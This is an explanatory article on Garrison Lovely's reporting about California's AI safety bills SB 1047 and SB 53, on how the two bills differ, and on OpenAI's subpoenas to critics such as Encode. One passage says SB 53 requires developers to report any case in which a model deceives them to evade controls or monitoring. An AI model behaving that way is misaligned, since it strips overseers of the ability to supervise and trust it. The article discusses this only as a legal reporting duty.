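# Garrison Lovely's Obsolete and California's SB 53

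## Who is Garrison Lovely, and what did Obsolete report about California's AI bills?

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist who writes the Substack newsletter Obsolete. In *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* (2025), he described the newsletter's subject as "the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics, and artificial intelligence." He has written cover stories for the left-wing magazines The Nation and Jacobin, and his work has also appeared in the New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg and The Guardian. In September 2026, OR Books published his book, also called *Obsolete*, about the AI industry's race to replace people and how to stop it.

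California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 1047 would have made the largest developers liable for disasters their models caused if their safeguards fell short, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It does not require the outside audits or the "kill switch" that The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* lists among SB 1047's requirements.

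Lovely covered SB 1047 closely between August and October 2024, mostly in publications other than Obsolete. Obsolete appears never to have published a post devoted to SB 53.

### The articles on SB 1047

Lovely published *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* in The Nation on 15 August 2024, while the bill awaited a vote in the state Assembly. The article argued that AI executives wanted regulation only until someone tried to regulate them. No major AI company then supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it openly, and OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made extensive changes, mainly dropping most enforcement before harm occurred and relying on liability afterwards.

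The article also compared opponents' claims with the bill's text. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm known in the industry as a16z, had said developers would need to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm." The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The firm also presented itself as the defender of "little tech", yet SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. Readers can check both rebuttals, but a third is weaker. Critics said the bill's emergency shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Lovely cited Wiener's statement that the rule was never meant to apply to such models, and an amendment making this explicit. If the text needed that amendment, the critics' reading of the earlier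 version may not have been so unreasonable.

Lovely wrote that the firm's partners had "brazenly lied". The article shows that some of their statements were wrong and that the firm had money at stake, including an investment in OpenAI, but it has no evidence of what the partners believed. Lovely said in a note to readers, *My article in The Nation* (2024), that more than a dozen sources had informed the piece and that he had focused on how industry responds to attempts at regulation. The next day he published a Substack post, which his list of forum posts titles "The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations".

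Lovely's article for The American Prospect, published in late August as the Assembly passed the bill, has the most original evidence of the series. The California Chamber of Commerce had promoted a poll showing more voters against SB 1047 than for it, and Lovely obtained the full results, which the Chamber had not at first published. The pollsters had told just over 1,000 Californians that the bill would create a new state agency, that it could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. After hearing this, 28 percent supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral.

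The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. That is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, and a Democratic strategist with no tie to the bill told Lovely that the question was "really badly biased". The AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours regulation, had found 59 percent support in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent later that month. Its question was also slanted, though less so, because it described liability for companies that "did not take appropriate precautions", and few respondents would want to excuse such companies.

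The same article examined donations to signatories of a letter in which eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely used data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, to add up career contributions from the biggest donors to the first three signatories, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. He counted $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Together these made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top 20 contributors. The figures include gifts from the companies' employees, and the three members' districts cover parts of Silicon Valley. The donations show a long financial relationship but do not establish that the money produced the letter.

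Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, at whose birthday party the governor had broken the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, a startup investor that had never formally lobbied in California before, hired another lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. In its summary on Lovely's author page, the magazine says Silicon Valley was lobbying the governor with "what can be seen as deceptive tactics". The poll fits that description, but hiring a governor's friends is a common lobbying practice. The magazine also corrected an earlier version of the article, which had wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz saw the poll data early.

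Supporters also had influence to use. In September, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters to the governor from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee. On 24 September, six days before Newsom's deadline, Lovely's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that more than 125 film and television figures had signed an open letter for the bill. They included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and J.J. Abrams, who had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign.

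Lovely took the letter as a sign of real conviction, since SB 1047 didn't address digital replicas or deepfakes, which affect actors directly. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly about entertainment, and had never campaigned for an AI bill outside its industry. Newsom had just signed two bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters. An anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told Lovely that some of them felt the governor had "played them", hoping they would mistake those two bills for everything they wanted.

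The Verge article also reports Newsom's own doubts. At a conference the week before, he had worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and about the state's lead in the industry. He asked, "What are demonstrable risks in AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" These remarks matter for judging what Lovely wrote after the veto because they suggest a motive besides pressure from donors and lobbyists.

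Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, while smaller ones might prove as dangerous. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), published in Jacobin, Lovely blamed an industry pressure campaign. He argued that AI companies mainly feared liability but could not say so in public, so they attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. He mocked Newsom's reason as a case for regulating neither large models nor small ones. This does not quite answer Newsom, who had called for broader rules covering both.

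The Jacobin article is stronger on conflicts of interest. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and prominent AI researcher, had attacked the bill in Fortune. Both the congressional letter and a statement by former House speaker Nancy Pelosi cited her. As Lovely pointed out, neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a new board of AI advisers and listed Li first.

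In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, published in The Guardian on 16 October, Lovely (2024) cited six statewide polls that had found strong majorities for SB 1047. Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for all six, but pointed to a September poll in which one such group let an opponent help test the arguments against it. In that poll, 62 percent of Californians still favoured the bill. That is decent evidence of public support, though we can infer little from it about how much voters cared.

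He thought Pelosi's statement was probably the "death knell". Her husband held stocks and options worth $16 million to $80 million in four large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, and Wiener was likely to run for her seat, perhaps against her daughter. Pelosi's spokesperson told Lovely that she owned no stocks and had no part in the trades. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from who had an interest and who spoke up, and nobody in the governor's office confirms it. The Guardian article also says the three members of Congress took more than $4 million "from the industry", a total that includes $1.5 million the earlier article had attributed to software companies in trade groups opposing the bill.

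### SB 53 and Obsolete in 2025

Lovely mentioned SB 53 in two short posts on the social network Bluesky. On 24 September 2025, after Newsom signalled in New York that he would sign the bill, Lovely called it a "pared down redux of SB 1047" and said that he and many others had expected this. On 29 September he noted the signing, a year to the day after the veto, and linked to the governor's announcement. None of the post titles in Obsolete's own lists, *Original reporting* and *Analysis*, mentions the bill.

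Obsolete's closest coverage of the subject was *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published on 29 June 2025. Republicans had put a clause into their federal budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as a condition of new broadband money. Congress had often replaced state laws with a national standard, but Lovely argued that it had almost never cancelled them without replacing them. He also wrote that OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for some kind of national framework. Supporters of the clause complained of conflicting state laws. Lovely publicly asked for two laws that a company could not obey at once. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute, one of the clause's loudest supporters, replied that states used 57 different definitions of AI, but he did not identify two such laws.

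In the post, Lovely calls SB 1047 "likely a major inspiration" for the ban. He offers no source for this, and he traces the idea of a ban to a May 2024 blog post by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, months before the veto. A remark by an anonymous consultant to the ban's opponents is more useful for understanding what came next. The consultant said that by demanding so much, the industry had made it harder for national Democrats to speak against any state AI bill, as Pelosi had done in 2024. Lovely applied this to New York's RAISE Act, another safety bill, and did not mention SB 53. The Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1.

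On 22 May, Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which covered a problem that SB 53 later addressed but named neither bill. The post compared Anthropic's 2023 safety policy with how the company released its model Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs to test for, before any model reached the third level. It released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections when its policy gave only general thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy through a formal process in October 2024. Lovely updated the post to say that a document on Anthropic's website did discuss the change. He also disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which had invested in Anthropic.

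Lovely's larger complaint was that a company could rewrite such a promise and risk only its reputation. Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar argument for SB 53, saying the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

Two other Obsolete posts from that summer mention neither bill. *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* (25 July) concerned damages for pirated books. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (21 August) disputed the view that OpenAI's GPT-5 was a failure. Lovely's main evidence was that reporters had compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older systems. He worried that officials were relaxing AI policy because of that mistake, but his examples came from Washington rather than California.

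In 2025, Obsolete mainly covered OpenAI's restructuring from a capped-profit business under a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven posts between February and October. They cover Elon Musk's offer for the company, the objections of former employees and Nobel laureates, and a letter OpenAI sent to California's attorney general. The last, from 28 October, covers the settlement that let the restructuring go ahead. On Bluesky on 10 October, Lovely also accused OpenAI of using the subpoenas it had served on its critics to intimidate political opponents.

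The restructuring suited a writer interested in capitalism and power because it would decide who controlled one of the world's most valuable AI companies and whether investors' profits had a ceiling. SB 1047 had offered a similar story, a popular bill with wealthy opponents, and in the Jacobin article Lovely summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Choosing stories this way makes for good reporting on donations, investments and lobbyists, but it leaves less room for what a law requires or for objections from people with nothing to gain. SB 53 had less of that kind of conflict, since everyone expected Newsom to sign it. Lovely may also have been silent on SB 53 simply because he was working on a book. When the restructuring settlement came out, a month after the signing, he wrote that he had come out of "book hibernation" to cover it.

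## What does SB 53 require, and why was it signed when SB 1047 was vetoed?

Both bills concern models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. SB 53 mostly lets the largest developers decide what their published safety plans contain, but requires them to follow those plans.

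### The two bills compared

The table draws on the final text of the vetoed bill in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. The entry on SB 53 and liability comes from *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
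|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or of large fine-tuned versions; operators of big computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety duties | Publish and follow a safety protocol; take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Large developers publish and follow a frontier AI framework; no duty of care, no bar on release |
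| Shutdown | Developers must be able to halt training and every copy they control | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Liability | Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm caused by AI |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
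| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Top penalty | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute, a public cloud cluster, if the state funds it | The same |

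For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's top penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine without showing harm if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. SB 53's fines are easier to trigger but far smaller. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the result as "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

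A framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become capable of causing a catastrophe, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company with undemanding thresholds can comply, but it must follow whatever it publishes. It can still rewrite its promises, as Lovely had complained that Anthropic did, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

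SB 53 requires developers to report only one kind of incident that involves no actual harm. They must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

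### One developer at two revenues

Under SB 53, a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and took in $600 million last year, together with its affiliates, is a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

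If the company's engineers discover an incident of the deceptive kind on 1 March, the company has until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and the Assembly committee reads the law as still requiring the 15-day report. If the company reports nothing, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or about 0.17 percent of its revenue. Failing to publish the transparency report would be a separate violation with its own fine.

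With $400 million in revenue, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't need a framework or have to send the state risk summaries, and its transparency report needs only the basic facts. It must still meet both reporting deadlines, and it can't make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers, who can sue the company. But SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the law sets no fine for the $400 million company if it ignores the 15-day deadline.

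### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's case even though he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that bad actors should face "severe consequences", and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to the bill's design. He wrote that selecting models by cost and computing power could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

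That month he asked three people to lead a study of the question: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford critic of SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about the safety of their systems, and outsiders would have ways to check it. The report favoured whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harms after release.

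The report also argued that lawmakers should count modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. Before the veto, Newsom had asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and this argument partly answered him. The report took no position on any bill.

Wiener had filed SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). After the June report, his office revised the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported. The version that left the Assembly privacy committee in July was still much stronger than the final law. By 5 September, amendments meant to satisfy opponents had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the top fine from $10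 million to $1 million.

Less prominent changes also mattered. The July version protected contractors who blew the whistle, but the final one does not, so the outside specialists companies hire to test their models for dangers have no protection under it. The Attorney General lost the power to update who the law covers, and the Department of Technology will instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature.

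Accounts that present the audits or the $10 million fine as law describe an earlier draft. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the final version, can also mislead readers because it quotes the trade group Chamber of Progress objecting to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the final text does not contain.

Sources also give different dates for final passage. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September. In LegiScan's history, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 13 September, by 29 votes to 8, but the site's list of roll calls includes that vote under both 12 and 13 September. The Senate's analysis for the vote is time-stamped 10:23 p.m. on 12 September, so the session may have run past midnight.

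### What the companies wanted

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, the company said that SB 53 relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It added that the requirements would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is a reasonable argument for a law, but Anthropic was also supporting rules that would require it to change little and would bind its competitors.

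OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed a different arrangement in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). California would treat a developer as compliant once it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane never named SB 53, but he warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", after a state law that critics blame for slowing construction. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing. Under the proposal, it could have satisfied California's rules without doing anything new.

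SB 53 contains a much smaller concession. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting, but only if that rule is at least substantially equivalent. Signing an agreement isn't enough, the European code doesn't count, and the duty to publish a framework remains. The Assembly committee describes this clause without linking it to OpenAI.

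Meta, which had openly opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Senate's list of registered opponents includes the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups, but no individual AI developer. Some of these groups had told the Assembly committee that they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes.

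The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in a joint letter that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size. They had some support from the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built influential models. But the Chamber, which had warned voters about fines on small startups in its 2024 poll, now objected that SB 53 was too lenient on small companies. The groups also objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", although SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. They asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty but did not get them.

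It is easier to argue from SB 53's text that the law is too weak. The working group wanted independent checks on companies' claims, and the July version would have provided them through audits. Under the final law, a large developer has to say how it uses outside assessors, but it may not need to use any. The state receives summaries written by the company. False summaries are illegal, but the Attorney General would most likely depend on a whistleblower to discover one, and SB 53 protects only employees responsible for critical risks. Existing labour law still protects other employees who report violations, but SB 53 protects fewer of those worried about a danger that breaks no law than SB 1047 would have.

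Starting with disclosure still has some merit. Wiener's office pointed out that under European rules companies send their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish them, so researchers and competitors can compare them. That benefit depends on how much companies publish and redact.

### Why Newsom signed it

Newsom (2025) emphasised the working group in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, calling its report a roadmap and saying that the law "builds on" it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president helped lead the group, described the bill's passage as the culmination of a yearlong rethink. The group clearly influenced the law's emphasis on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. It also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a second bill by the same senator after vetoing the first.

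The group's report explains less about the final terms. Legislators removed the audits even though the group had stressed independent evaluation, and kept a revenue threshold despite the group's warning. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both quoted the report to support their case. When Newsom signed the law, the group's three leaders gave it rather measured praise, saying in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" their principles.

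SB 53 also fails some of the tests in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by computing power and leaves out smaller, specialised ones, and its coverage doesn't depend on where a system is used. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom had asked for severe consequences, but the maximum fine for a company just over the revenue threshold is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered the wrong models, he should have had a similar objection to SB 53.

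Of the changes from SB 1047, the one in what companies must do best fits Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. His complaint about strict standards for basic functions is much weaker against a law that mainly requires companies to publish and follow a plan. He also wanted evidence, and SB 53 requires companies to supply some. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that in August Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint". The bill still had audits and larger fines then, before the September amendments, so its basic design had already won over at least one critic.

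Industry resistance was weaker too. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In 2025, one leading developer endorsed SB 53, and the opposition came mainly from trade groups. This must have made signing easier, but it is hard to treat as a separate cause because, as Anthropic wrote in its letter, the companies objected less to a bill that required less of them.

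Federal inaction alone can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, since he had also mentioned Congress's inaction in the veto message. But it may have mattered more in 2025. In 2024 he could point to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, but by the time of the working group's final report, the federal government had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

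The best-supported explanation is therefore that SB 53 was milder than SB 1047. The working group supplied much of the bill's form and some political cover. It is not known whether Newsom would have signed the July version, which included audits and a $10 million fine. He may have contributed to the changes, since Wiener thanked him at the signing for "working with us to refine the legislation".

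## Why did OpenAI subpoena Encode and other critics?

OpenAI's lawyers linked the company's critics to Elon Musk about three months before the first subpoenas. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), published in Obsolete, Lovely revealed a 13-page letter, dated 15 May, from the lawyers to Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Bonta had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring, which a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups had criticised.

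The letter was ostensibly about the coalition, but it mentions Musk by name nearly 20 times. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative" to advance their own commercial interests. They said legal arguments against the restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". They also faulted the coalition for saying that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. Lovely pointed out that the public understood the plan this way when the coalition wrote on 9 April, and that OpenAI did not abandon the plan until 5 May.

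OpenAI was much friendlier in emails to individual members of the coalition, in which its representatives offered "a different kind of partnership, one built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the letter and the email to Lovely and complained that the company was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Lovely called the approach "two-faced". That is fair, although the lawyers never directly say in the passages he quotes that Musk paid or directed the coalition. Not for Private Gain, a separate group of critics, told Lovely that it had no funding from Musk or any other OpenAI competitor.

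### How the Musk lawsuit reached outsiders

Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it was abandoning its charitable purpose. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena people outside the case. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a "relentless" campaign to harm it through press attacks, social media, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. The bid was an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer made that February. On 12 August, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025).

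OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask outsiders about Musk's money. If he had secretly paid advocacy groups to attack the company, it could have argued that the payments were part of his campaign against it, though the opening statement of its counterclaims does not list such payments among his tactics. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that it was "really hard" to see how the question was relevant to the lawsuit when the links were so speculative.

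Encode had a closer connection to the case because it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. An amicus brief gives a court an outsider's view, so filing one did not make Encode a party to the lawsuit. Encode is a small AI policy nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15.

### Who received subpoenas

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

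On 19 August, a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was in California, and his roommate texted him about the visit. The subpoenas for him and his organisation arrived by email. The headline of Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* makes the encounter sound more dramatic than it was.

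The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September. According to Gizmodo's account of its report, OpenAI wanted documents about Musk and Meta, and at least two other groups had received similar demands. Calvin waited until 10 October, 11 days after Newsom signed SB 53, to reveal that OpenAI had also demanded his communications about the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports his explanation that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. He spoke up partly because of a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53.

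That month NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Field also named seven: Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. At least three of them, the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST, had filed no brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI.

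### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon responded to Calvin by publishing the list of requests. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the list in full. The requests refer to "You or ENCODE", so the list probably comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin.

| Request | Documents demanded | Limited to Musk, other named outsiders or a takeover bid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in forming Encode | Yes |
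| 2 and 3 | Coordination or communications with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funding sources, with names, amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | No |
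| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's February 2025 letter of intent, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Meta and Zuckerberg are on the list because of the takeover bid. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI told the court in August that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent.

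OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53. It asked for the group's full list of funders and everything the group had on OpenAI's governance, restructuring and investors. Johnston said that complying would have meant naming almost everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Some of those conversations were confidential. The Midas Project had used them for The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business.

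OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for all its documents on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier, and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. It also asked the San Francisco Foundation specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and demanded everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance.

### Intimidation or routine discovery?

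Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating a bill to regulate it. He said that if the company had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". But it had also demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. People may stop talking to a group like Encode if they worry that OpenAI will read their messages, even if the company never obtains them. That risk was especially important for SB 53, which aimed in part to protect employees who report dangers.

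Kwon replied that Encode had chosen to enter the dispute. He wrote that it had quickly filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and denied that it was related to opposition to SB 53, which he said OpenAI had never opposed. However, Lehane's letter that August had proposed a way for the company to comply without doing anything new.

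Encode's brief explains why OpenAI asked Encode about Musk. Page disputed that such subpoenas were routine. He said that nonprofits often file briefs on policy questions and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He added that the brief included information on Encode's funding. But he accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to ask outsiders for evidence of harassment by Musk, provided its requests were well founded and narrow.

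Evidence that Musk had coordinated Encode's work on SB 53 might have helped OpenAI's counterclaims, but the company demanded everything Encode had on the bill, whoever was involved. Kwon said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate them down. Yet when the same lawyers asked about the open letter, they limited the request to Musk's involvement, and they could have done the same for SB 53. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. The request therefore probably reflected a deliberate interest in the bill, not just standard wording.

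SB 53 is a much weaker explanation for the other subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute received one on 2 October, after Newsom had signed the bill, although its president, Max Tegmark, had personally received one in August. Page's explanation fits the recipients better, because Encode, the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans. So had the San Francisco Foundation, which wanted the attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. Page had a stake in the dispute, having worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing the restructuring, but Kwon described the targets in much the same way. In a second post, he said several organisations, some of them "suddenly newly formed", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about their funding and coordination.

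Kwon offered little reason to suspect Musk's involvement beyond the groups' agreement with him about the restructuring. Many people who disliked Musk also objected to it, and Page said that all four groups he had listed had publicly criticised Musk. Johnston answered that the Midas Project was 19 months old and had once written that Musk's management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Its public tax filing showed income below $75,000 the previous year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," Johnston told Field. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. A company suing over a secret campaign would not have to take such denials at face value, but OpenAI did not need every document about its own governance to check them.

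According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". That information would help in judging a group's motives, but it goes well beyond Musk's alleged harassment. Page argued that companies have no general legal right to learn who pays their critics.

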